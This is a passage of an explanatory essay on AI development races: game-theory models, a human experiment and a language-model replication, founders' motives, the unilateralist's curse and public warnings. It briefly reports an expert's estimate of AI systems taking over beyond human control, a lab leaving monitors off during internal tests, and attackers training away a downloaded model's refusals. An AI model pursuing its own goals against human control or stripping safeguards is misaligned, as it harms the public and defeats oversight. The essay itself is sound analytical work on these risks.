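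A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team does not care which team succeeds, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The cost is the added danger in cases where the team would have won anyway, which is ε/n. Gain and cost balance when

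s = μ/(en),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. More enmity or more teams therefore means less safety.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. With μ set at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
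|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge of teams' capabilities raises the danger because teams can better tell when a risk is worth taking. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety because it has little other hope of winning. If all capabilities are public, the leader cuts safety when the second team is close behind. But when skill matters little and enmity between teams is low, making all capabilities public can be safer than letting each team know only its own.

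This seems to count against telling companies how advanced their rivals are. But each team in the model chooses its safety level only once, so it cannot respond to what the others do. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate g. The firms are in danger whenever the more advanced one gets ahead of safety. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. What happens depends on the hazard, a measure of how quickly disaster becomes likely:

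- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot keep up a safe pace together, because each gains by racing.
- Above (1 − g)α, a safe pace is stable and an endless race is not, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival keeps racing.
- Between the two, either outcome is stable, and a firm that expects its rival to race will race too.

In the middle range, firms keep to a safe pace because each knows that if it cheats, the other will start racing. This threat fails if a firm can hide its progress long enough to build a large lead. Fudenberg and Koh therefore find that secrecy about companies' internal AI models makes a safe pace harder to sustain. When firms can respond to what they learn, information about rivals also deters cheating. A model in which firms choose only once leaves out this benefit.

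But learning sooner whether a rival has stopped does not always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study firms that cannot restart once they stop. A firm that will soon find out has a reason to wait for its rival to stop first, and if both wait, neither stops. Every equilibrium of the model ends in disaster when firms have little confidence that their rival is rational enough to stop.

### When does a rule help, and how much?

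A rule against rushing does not always help. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, modelled developers who can ignore safety and work s times as fast as careful ones. Those who do have a probability p of a setback that wipes out their gains. Developers tend to copy successful behaviour.

If a large prize is close, universal rushing brings it s times sooner, but each developer keeps its gains only with probability 1 − p. Developers as a group therefore do better by being careful when s(1 − p) is less than 1, or

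p > 1 − 1/s.

It takes a higher risk to make individual developers careful. Someone who rushes takes the whole prize from a careful rival and half of it from another who rushes. A careful developer gets half against a careful rival and nothing otherwise. Rushing is thus three times as rewarding before allowing for speed and setbacks, and care spreads only when

p > 1 − 1/(3s).

If rushing makes a developer one and a half times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%.

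| Chance of a setback | Best for developers as a group | What they do | Effect of regulating for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Rushing | Rush | Harmful, because it delays the benefits |
| 33% to 78% | Care | Rush | Helpful |
| Above 78% | Care | Are careful | None, because they are already careful |

If the prize is far away, the income developers earn in the meantime matters more. Under some conditions they are then too cautious, and a policy that encouraged risk-taking would make them better off.

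The warning about harmful regulation is sound for risks that fall on the developers, but weaker for catastrophic AI, because the model includes only the developers' payoffs. Han and colleagues found the same pattern when developers shared setbacks, but a disaster that struck the public would justify regulation at lower levels of risk than the table gives.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much difference a common rule could make. It models three companies from the point where AI automates machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. If the companies race, they take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule limited the share of compute each could use for capability research, they would take 69 months, and the chance would fall to about 4%.

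These figures are illustrative, since the 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan adjusts the strength of competition so that companies choose to race at that speed. The model assumes that the danger ends when the period does. The comparisons between policies are more informative. A company that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow only part of the way. Requiring every company to devote a quarter of its compute to safety lowers the chance of catastrophe only to 54%, because each still gains as much by speeding up. Gan makes the same criticism of a voluntary accord on safety controls and audits that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, because it sets no limit on speed.

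Gan also distinguishes companies' desire to be first from their disregard for the danger to others as reasons for haste. On average, the contest to be first accounts for 65% of the difference in risk between racing and following a common rule, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%. In the model, if every company published its discoveries immediately, nobody could get ahead, and they would all slow to the coordinated pace. Actual publication is slower and less complete, and it also helps foreign rivals.

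Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they move some of those resources from safety to speed. Mergers could therefore reduce the danger, although they would also concentrate power. Limiting firms' resources always delays AGI, but when there are few firms it can increase the risk, because they have less to spend on safety.

### How do people play the game?

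Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested such a race on people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They paired volunteers online, and each played a company. Each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved the company one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and had a larger immediate payoff. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 points, and tied players shared them.

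A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

A race lasted nine rounds on average under these rules. Two players who always chose safe development would each have earned about 59 points. Two who always chose unsafe development would have averaged about 61 points each in the 10% group, 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group. Players in all three groups often chose unsafe development, even though two players who always did so in the 60% and 90% groups would have earned far less than two who always chose safe development.

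The researchers registered two main predictions in advance: that people would choose unsafe development less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that a separate test of willingness to gamble would predict who chose it. The results supported neither prediction. The 10% group, which they added later, differed modestly from the others in a simple comparison of averages, but the level of risk had no statistically significant direct effect in regressions covering 338 participants and 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards.

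Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns. The clearest was that a player's odds of choosing unsafe development were more than twice as high if a rival had just chosen it. The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In one version of the analysis, players who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development if both players had been safe in the previous round. That result was only just statistically significant, and it was not significant in another version. A simpler analysis pointed slightly the other way. Because the researchers looked for these patterns after seeing the data, a new experiment would need to confirm them.

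The failed prediction about risk suggests that raising the danger from high to very high may do little to slow people who are already racing, at least when they risk only losing points. If the finding about how people respond to rivals holds up, it is also a reason to act early, before one competitor's haste leads the others to rush.

### Can language models stand in for people?

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game. In the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56% of the time, compared with 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano and between 73% and 83% for three Gemini models. These percentages describe moves in a game and do not show which models are safer to use.

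GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average but did not play like a typical group of people. The researchers sorted the games by their sequences of moves and found eleven common patterns. People used all eleven, while more than half of GPT-5.4-nano's games fitted none of them.

A model can also make a legal move without following the game. When the researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the current state of the race correctly only 37% of the time and expected payoffs 17% of the time. Stronger models may do better, but the researchers did not run the same full test on the other models.

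The prompt's wording also affected the models' choices. Under the same rules, Qwen chose unsafe development anywhere from never to about a third of the time, depending on the story used to present the game. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose it more often in last place than in the lead, but the pattern reversed when the prompt described its company's executive as fond of risk. Someone using such simulations to predict what AI companies will do could get very different answers by changing the prompt.

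### How far do these games apply to real companies?

Formal models show what follows from a set of payoffs, but not whether companies face those payoffs. In the invented example, everyone knows the chance of disaster, but real developers disagree about it, and a company that thinks the danger is tiny may rush without facing any dilemma. Companies can also negotiate, sign contracts and ask for laws, and their staff can object or resign. The volunteers in the experiment risked only their own earnings, whereas a serious AI accident would harm people who had no part in the decision.

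Most of the models also assume that safety measures slow development. They often do, but OpenAI could have avoided some of its lapses before the Hugging Face attack with little delay. Competition may have contributed to those lapses, but so did disorganisation, which a company without rivals could also have. Anthropic's six-week delay also does not fit the simplest prisoner's dilemma, in which nobody slows down alone. Either Anthropic's payoffs differ from those in the model, or the delay is too short for the company to lose much of its lead.

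Expert opinion gives some support to the concern about racing. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report a Delphi study from late 2025 in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over the next five years. Participants answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and could then revise their answers. One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", in which developers or states race for advantage and become more likely to release unsafe systems. The experts rated its severity at 3.49 out of 5, tied with dangerous AI capabilities for the highest rating. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that a race between the United States and China could weaken safety in the same way.

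The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from competition at 16.6% if governments and organisations carried on as usual. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in costs, so this is not an estimate of human extinction. With practical safeguards in place, their estimate fell to between 5% and 10%, while five other risks stayed above 10%. The experts seem to regard competition as one of the more manageable severe risks. These figures are averages of opinions, and Saeri and colleagues warn against reading them as measured frequencies.

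The payoffs decide the outcome, and liability could change them, but only if it were heavy. In the invented example, if a developer that rushed had a one in four chance of being caught, the penalty would have to be almost 10, nearly the value of the prize, to make care the better choice. If the developer had to pay only after a disaster, the penalty would have to exceed 12, more than the prize itself. A company might be unable to pay that much, and after the worst disasters there might be no court to collect it. Liability is therefore better suited to smaller accidents, or to careless conduct that inspectors can find before anything goes wrong.

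Customers could change the payoffs by preferring the careful developer. In the example, a developer that rushes alone wins 90% of the time. If customers' distrust of hasty work cut this below about 59%, each developer would do better to be careful, whatever its rival did. The same would be true if followers caught up so quickly that being first brought little advantage.

A reputation for care can attract staff and customers, but people can reward only the precautions they can see. Customers notice when a product leaks their data or deletes their files, but they had no way to know that OpenAI had left its monitors off during internal tests.

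## Do some developers want to build it whatever the danger?

Critics of the AI companies often lump together developers who fear AI but think it will be safer if they develop it themselves, those who doubt it is dangerous, and those who accept the danger in pursuit of another goal. No single measure would restrain all three groups.

What people wrote in private, or before they had much money at stake, is better evidence of their reasons than what they say in public now. Even private messages can mislead, because founders write them to win over partners.

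### Fear of AI as a reason to build it

Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and sued it in 2024, and the dispute made many of the founders' emails public. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* begins with a message Altman sent Musk on May 25, 2015. Altman had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would hire many of the field's top 50 or so researchers, belong to the world through a nonprofit, and support regulation. In November he planned bylaws that would require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity.

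Musk soon wanted OpenAI to hurry because he feared Google. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be "really bad news". He wanted OpenAI to achieve something significant within six to nine months.

Altman's email is fairly good evidence because he did not write it for the public, though he was trying to win over someone who already worried about AI. Musk's later account is weaker evidence. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports Musk's testimony that OpenAI exists because Larry Page, Google's co-founder, called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over digital life. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) quotes a report that places the insult at Musk's 44th birthday party. Musk turned 44 a month after Altman's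 email, so the insult cannot have started the project unless Page had also said it earlier.

According to Roytburg, OpenAI's founders realised by 2017 that a nonprofit could not raise enough to build advanced AI. "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it," Musk wrote in an email quoted by Fortune (2024). He wanted majority control, lost a power struggle with Altman and left in 2018. According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), he argued at the trial that only keeping AI away from people who want to profit from it would stop it "killing us all", then acknowledged that his own company, xAI, is for-profit. The jury found for OpenAI, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) valued at $852 billion. People who were first motivated by fear of AI now also have fortunes that depend on building it, and their conduct alone doesn't show which motive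 is stronger.

Amodei gives a similar reason for founding Anthropic. He joined the field in 2014, hoping that AI would speed up medical research, and was working on its risks by 2016. He writes that he expected a careful company to make other companies' models safer as well as its own, partly because its published risk analyses would help the public supervise the industry. He adds that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first. His co-founder Jack Clark writes in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025) that people can neither fully explain nor predict what happens inside AI systems, and calls this "inherently very scary".

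### "If I don't build it, someone else will"

Altman's premise that others will build advanced AI anyway can be true. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, OpenAI and Google would carry on. But the premise justifies building it only if the newcomer would be more careful than the rival, has a real chance of building it first, and doesn't make the rival hurry.

Suppose a lone developer would build a powerful AI with a 30% chance of disaster. A more careful newcomer would run a 20% risk, and has an even chance of finishing first. If nothing else changes, the newcomer's entry lowers the chance of disaster to 25%. But if competition leads each of them to take five percentage points more risk, the chance is back at 30%. In general, entering reduces the danger only if

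w × d > h,

where w is the newcomer's chance of winning, d is how much lower its risk is than the rival's, and h is the risk that competition adds. With a one in ten chance of winning, the newcomer in this example would make things worse if its entry added more than one percentage point.

The argument also leaves out timing. Even if AI is inevitable in the long run, it may arrive years earlier because a particular group worked on it. OpenAI's founders seem to have believed that a few people mattered a great deal. Altman wanted the top 50 people, and in February 2016 his co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote that powerful ideas come from top people and that large computing clusters matter less. If he was right, those people could have delayed AI by declining to work on it, and the extra time might have gone to safety research.

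A rival's skill is easy to overestimate. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes how the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could produce an explosion of unprecedented power. He decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues and started the British bomb project. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project, which continued without him even though his original reason for the work no longer held.

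The argument that others will build it anyway is self-defeating when every developer relies on it. Five companies might each be willing to hold back from building a dangerous system if the other four did. But if each expects the others to go ahead, all five build, and each can then cite the other four as proof that it was right. Something like this has happened, with each new company giving the existing ones another rival to worry about. Altman proposed OpenAI as an alternative to Google, former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, and Musk started xAI after leaving OpenAI.

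A reckless company can use the argument as easily as a careful one. If all five companies in the example are sincere, they have a reason to seek an agreement with one another, as Hassabis and Amodei said they would prefer.

### Did the race to the top mainly add another racer?

Amodei's "race to the top" implies that h in the formula above can be negative, because a careful newcomer makes its rivals more careful too. He writes that the phrase does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He says competition for staff, customers and good publicity spreads responsible practices. He compares this process to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate it because nobody directs it.

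Mowshowitz thinks the benefit of this isn't worth the harm, because Anthropic also draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence. He argues that if even Anthropic's safeguards are inadequate, rivals who copy them still won't be safe, and they will reach the dangerous point sooner. Amodei concedes that the method works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic could therefore improve its rivals' safety practices from second place, without pushing the frontier forward.

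Mowshowitz likes Amodei's practice of asking recruits to tell other companies why they chose Anthropic, but thinks their answers may be unreliable evidence. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise its safety practices, so rivals may overestimate how much these practices matter to job-seekers. Mowshowitz still thinks the effect is usually good.

Amodei accepts that Anthropic has made many mistakes, but he argues that its record supports the strategy overall because it has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz concludes from the same record that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when doing so hurts the company.

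Nobody can know how the industry would have developed without Anthropic. If OpenAI and Google were already going as fast as they could, another competitor did little to speed them up. That defence was more convincing when Anthropic was a small follower. By September 2026, the commentator Alberto thought that Anthropic and OpenAI dominated progress at the frontier and that others would struggle to catch up. A company in that position helps set the pace others have to match. Alberto considers Amodei mostly honest, noting that he called for safety regulation long before he had the power to bring it about, but Amodei's honesty does not show that the strategy worked.

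### Developers who doubt the danger or fear delay more

Some people want to move fast because they think AI will save lives. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who invests in AI companies, wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that slowing AI down will lead to deaths, and that preventing an AI that could have saved people is "a form of murder". Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, now Meta, made a related point in 2016. He said the danger from AI seemed "farfetched" and much less likely than disasters from disease and violence, according to a journalist's message in the OpenAI archive.

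Others mainly deny the danger. Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, told the BBC in 2023 that fears of AI threatening humanity were "preposterously ridiculous". He thinks people who expect machines to seize power are projecting human nature onto them, and that engineers would not build a system they found to be unsafe. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, said in a 2025 speech that "fear of AI is exaggerated" and that some of those who stir it up benefit from it, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). The "effective accelerationists", an online movement, go further and treat market-driven technological progress as both inevitable and good.

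The argument that delaying advanced AI would lead to deaths is serious, and simple arithmetic helps to test it. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a third of those deaths, a one-year delay would mean 20 million more deaths, or 0.25% of the roughly 8 billion people alive. The delay would still save more of those people than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 0.25 percentage points. Even if AI could prevent every death, the threshold would be only 0.75 points. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10%, and thinks an extra year of safety work could lower it to 9%, should accept the delay.

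So the case against delay depends on believing either that the danger is tiny or that waiting would do little to reduce it. People who believe either have no reason to want an agreement with their rivals. Evidence of danger might change their minds, and a law would bind them even if it didn't. LeCun's remark about unsafe systems suggests that he, at least, would not build one if he thought it was too dangerous.

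### Why one optimist may be enough

Even if every developer wanted only what was best for everyone, a few optimists could decide the outcome. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. It arises when each member of a group can act alone, the action affects all of them, and each relies on their own judgement of whether it would do good. People will sometimes misjudge, and whoever has the most optimistic estimate goes ahead.

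Suppose a step is in fact too dangerous, and each of N developers has an independent probability p of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all of them judge correctly is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each developer independently has a 10% chance of taking the step, the chance that at least one does is 41% with five developers and 65% with ten. This is true even if no developer is selfish or biased towards optimism. Competition would raise the chance further.

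The figures assume that errors are independent, but AI developers' errors are not. Developers read the same research, hire from one another and use similar tests. If all ten always made the same judgement, the chance that at least one would err would stay at 10%. If they shared a judgement half the time and judged independently the other half, it would be about 38%. The drawback of shared judgement is that all ten would make the same mistake. The curse also applies only if one developer's action is enough to cause the harm, which fits an uncontrollable superintelligence or the publication of a dangerous model better than it fits most product releases.

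If five independent developers with the same 10% error rate decide separately, the chance that at least one wrongly goes ahead is 41%. A majority vote would cut that to less than 1%, because at least three would have to be wrong. Developers who can't hold a vote could still allow for the curse by asking what they would believe if they knew everyone else had decided against the step. In one of the paper's models, developers estimate the step's value with some random error. A lone developer should go ahead whenever its estimate is above zero. With four developers, each should go ahead only if its estimate is more than one standard deviation of that error above zero.

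A vote among AI companies might still be too optimistic. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people lack the means to take a step only because they decided long ago that it was a bad idea. Someone who thought frontier AI too dangerous to build is unlikely to be running an AI company. The voters would then be the people who had already judged the risk acceptable, and most of the people a disaster would harm would have no vote. National law gives more of the public a say, but the most optimistic government may still permit what the others forbid.

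The curse can also work against caution. If a pause needs all ten developers to join, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging the pause harmful, the same formula gives a 65% chance that at least one refuses.

Another objection is that many people who defied their peers did good, such as Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes this its main complaint. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom and colleagues concede the point but reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that societies used to be so deferential that some extra defiance helped. For AI, it matters more whether people can undo a mistake. Societies have survived bad decisions by individual dissenters, but that is little comfort about a step that could be irreversible. The historical record does support protecting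 employees who reveal what their company is doing.

### Those who would welcome a successor

A few researchers have argued that AI should take humanity's place. In *Mind Children* (1988, excerpted at organism.earth), the roboticist Hans Moravec describes a future in which the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". In *Superhumanism*, a 1995 interview for Wired, Platt asked him whether this meant humanity's demise. "I don't consider it a demise," Moravec answered. He saw robots as a continuation of humanity, much as children are of their parents, and expected them to survive catastrophes that would kill biological people. He thought people would freely choose each improved robot in the market. He also compared people like himself to mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder, implying that AI is inevitable, a prospect he welcomed.

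Hugo de Garis, who led an artificial-brain project at Xiamen University in China, comes closest to wanting AI built whatever the danger. In *The Artilect War* (2008), he predicts a bitter division over whether to build "artilects", machines with mental capacities trillions of trillions of times greater than a human's. He calls supporters Cosmists and opponents Terrans. In *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, he writes that Cosmists would see building artilects as a religion and the destiny of the human species, while Terrans would fear that artilects might exterminate people as pests. He told Vice that stopping at the "puny present level" would be tragic, though he accepted that continuing risked human extinction.

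Sutton's position is milder. He told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that succession to digital intelligence, or to humans augmented by it, is inevitable, for the following reasons:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single, agreed view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human level, and will reach superintelligence.
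4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton's first premise is true but does not prove enough for his argument, because countries have agreed to limit particular technologies without agreeing on how to run the world. The last premise is doubtful if people can build highly intelligent systems that do not seek power, which is one aim of alignment research. An argument about what will eventually happen also does not show that it must happen soon, or that care along the way is pointless. Sutton says that outcomes could be good or bad, that people should try to make the future good, and that change should be voluntary rather than imposed.

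Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes a 2025 Wall Street Journal essay whose writer asked Sutton whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity. Sutton answered that there was nothing sacred about human DNA. If humans really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, he said, "I think it would be OK". His approval is conditional, but few people outside the field would accept the condition.

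Page's views are known only from other people's reports. Musk testified that he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page said this would be fine as long as AI survived, according to Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*. Musk is a business rival of Google and was trying to win a lawsuit. The physicist Max Tegmark, who also heard the two men argue, gives a less extreme account in his book *Life 3.0*. He recalls Page saying that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. The Christian Post quotes Tegmark's recollection that Page also feared "AI paranoia" would delay a digital utopia. Tegmark's account confirms the insult and Page's general outlook, but the remark about extinction comes only from Musk.

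The computer scientist Jaron Lanier told the same Wall Street Journal writer that few people hold such beliefs, but that those who do "happen to be positioned in stations of great influence". Kulveit, in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, expects these ideas to spread because the risks of AI are painful to think about, and a doctrine that presents AI replacing humanity as heroic or inevitable eases this. That could explain why people adopt the view, but it doesn't show that the view is wrong.

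People can also give up the wish to build advanced AI whatever the danger. Yudkowsky, now one of the best-known opponents of superintelligence, declared in 1998 that his first allegiance was "to the Singularity, not humanity", according to Arc Magazine. The Singularity was a name for the moment when technological change becomes too fast for people to follow. In 2000 he founded an institute to bring it about.

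### Who has the means?

Building superintelligence takes more than wanting to. By 1979, after ten years of work, Moravec had a robot that reached its destination three times out of four and took five hours to travel 90 feet. OpenAI's founders had wealthy backers and some of the best researchers in the field, but its nonprofit raised less than about $140 million from Musk and other donors, far below the billions a year that Musk thought necessary. A frontier developer today needs huge numbers of advanced chips, the money to run them and staff with rare skills, which rules out nearly everyone.

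The barrier could fall if somebody found a much cheaper method. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* reports that Sutton and his colleague Khurram Javed are aiming for a trillion-parameter mind that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. They have not built it, but if they or anyone else did, control over chips would restrain far fewer people.

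People who want to use AI to do harm need far fewer resources, because someone else has already paid for the training. In January 2016 Sutskever warned his co-founders that publishing all their research could make it easy for "someone unscrupulous" with an overwhelming amount of hardware to build an unsafe AI. That person would still have needed the hardware, whereas an attacker with a downloadable model can skip the most expensive stage and train away the model's refusals. Training is also getting cheaper. The militants in Yemen who used Claude did not have to train a model. Such people could cause grave harm with a capable enough model, but they are not the ones developing the most advanced AI.

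Greg Brockman, another of OpenAI's founders, hoped in 2016 that many AI agents with about the same capabilities could keep any one bad actor in check. This might work against cyberattacks if defenders repair flaws quickly. It seems less likely to work against biological weapons, because one successful attack could spread before anyone responded.

People who say they fear AI run most of the leading frontier projects. Altman, Amodei, Musk and Hassabis have all described it as dangerous. Zuckerberg, whose company also trains large models, is the clearest exception if he still thinks as he did in 2016. Moravec, de Garis and Sutton have not run a frontier company. Page no longer manages Google, but he and his co-founder Sergey Brin control most of the shareholder votes in its parent company. The heads of Chinese developers are harder to judge because no lawsuit has made their early emails public.

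Someone who welcomes succession could affect what a company builds without running it. An engineer responsible for safeguards or monitoring could neglect them, and a single manager could approve a risky experiment. Lanier says that views welcoming succession are common at researchers' dinners and parties, but nobody has measured how many of the people who hold them work on frontier models.

Developers who fear AI can also end up acting the same way as those who are indifferent to the danger. A developer who thinks AI is very dangerous but impossible to stop can justify building it at any level of risk, unless they name a condition under which they would stop, as Amodei has. Altman's 2015 email contained no such condition, although under his plan the board could have blocked a dangerous release.

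## Have warnings slowed AI, or stopped other technologies?

Five public warnings about advanced AI drew wide attention between March 2023 and November 2026. No leading developer stopped work in response to any of them, although some companies slowed a little in 2026. The warnings' effects on opinion and law are easier to see. Other technologies have a longer record of people choosing not to do things they knew how to do.

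### The warnings and what developers did next

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published that March, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called for a public, verifiable pause that included every key developer, and for governments to impose one if the companies did not act quickly. The companies would use the time to write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. The letter's 31,810 signatories included Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) explained that other AI research and products already on sale could continue.

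No leading company paused after the letter. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented when Fortune (2023) reported it. In April Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, its rival to GPT-4. Musk announced xAI in July, less than four months after signing. The letter asked for a joint pause, so a company could have agreed with it and still waited for the others, but none publicly tried to arrange one.

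In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence warning that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the other signatories included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited computer scientists, but nobody from Meta's leadership. The statement did not specify any action for companies to take, and they went on building larger models.

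The Los Angeles Times (2023) asked whether the statement was a marketing ploy, since a product that might end the world sounds powerful. Marketing cannot be the whole explanation, because Altman had expressed the same fear privately in 2015, when he had nothing to sell. But the companies gave up nothing by signing, so their signatures are weak evidence that they would accept a slower pace.

The next statement, launched on October 22, 2025, demanded a ban on superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and the public wanted it. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon among the signatories. The heads of the leading AI companies, who had signed the statement about extinction, did not sign this one. Within five weeks OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had each released a more capable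 model.

Jacob Coxon resigned in early September 2026 after three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He said OpenAI staff had not understood what was at stake, while Anthropic staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first". He asked other researchers to consider calling for different conditions instead of carrying on because "it's happening anyway".

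Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that he left two months before his shares would have vested. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, backed him publicly, as Hubinger did. Marks wrote that more senior employees are more worried, and that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

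OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some training before Coxon resigned, while they investigated what their models had done in cyber tests. OpenAI's pause lasted two weeks in August, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). On August 28 it began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, which it released on September 3. Coxon may have hastened Amodei's call for a slowdown later that month, although Amodei attributes his call to faster progress and the Hugging Face attack.

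Paul Christiano gave his warning in three lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that made ChatGPT possible, and until 2026 he headed safety at the American government's main AI agency. In Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he says there is a high risk that within three years AI systems will take over, meaning that they pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and people can no longer stop them. He would put the chance at about 50% if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He expects them to be more careful than that, but still considers the risk exceptionally high.

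Christiano stresses that any such number is subjective. In September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). The 50% estimate applies if nobody takes extra care, so it does not contradict the lower figures.

Christiano thinks developers should probably slow down now, and in a later interview he called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. The leading companies still released new models that month. Anthropic announced its six-week delay three weeks after his first lecture, but it had been asking for a slower pace since September. Unlike most people who warn about AI, Christiano has some formal power over a developer. He joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September and sits on the committee that oversees safety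 and security throughout OpenAI. If the committee holds back a model because of the dangers he describes, that will be better evidence of his influence than anything so far.

### What the warnings did to opinion and law

Coxon's message reached far more people than similar ones had. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares it with two earlier posts about resigning over safety. Jan Leike's, on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's, on leaving Anthropic in February 2026, drew about 1 million. Coxon's passed 100 million within days. The argument had hardly changed, so something else must explain most of the difference.

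Lichtenberg's main explanation is that the public had turned against the industry in the meantime. In February and March 2026, a majority of Americans opposed data centres for the first time. By September, 64% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity prices. These polls were about data centres rather than extinction, and someone who fears a larger electricity bill may have no opinion about superintelligence.

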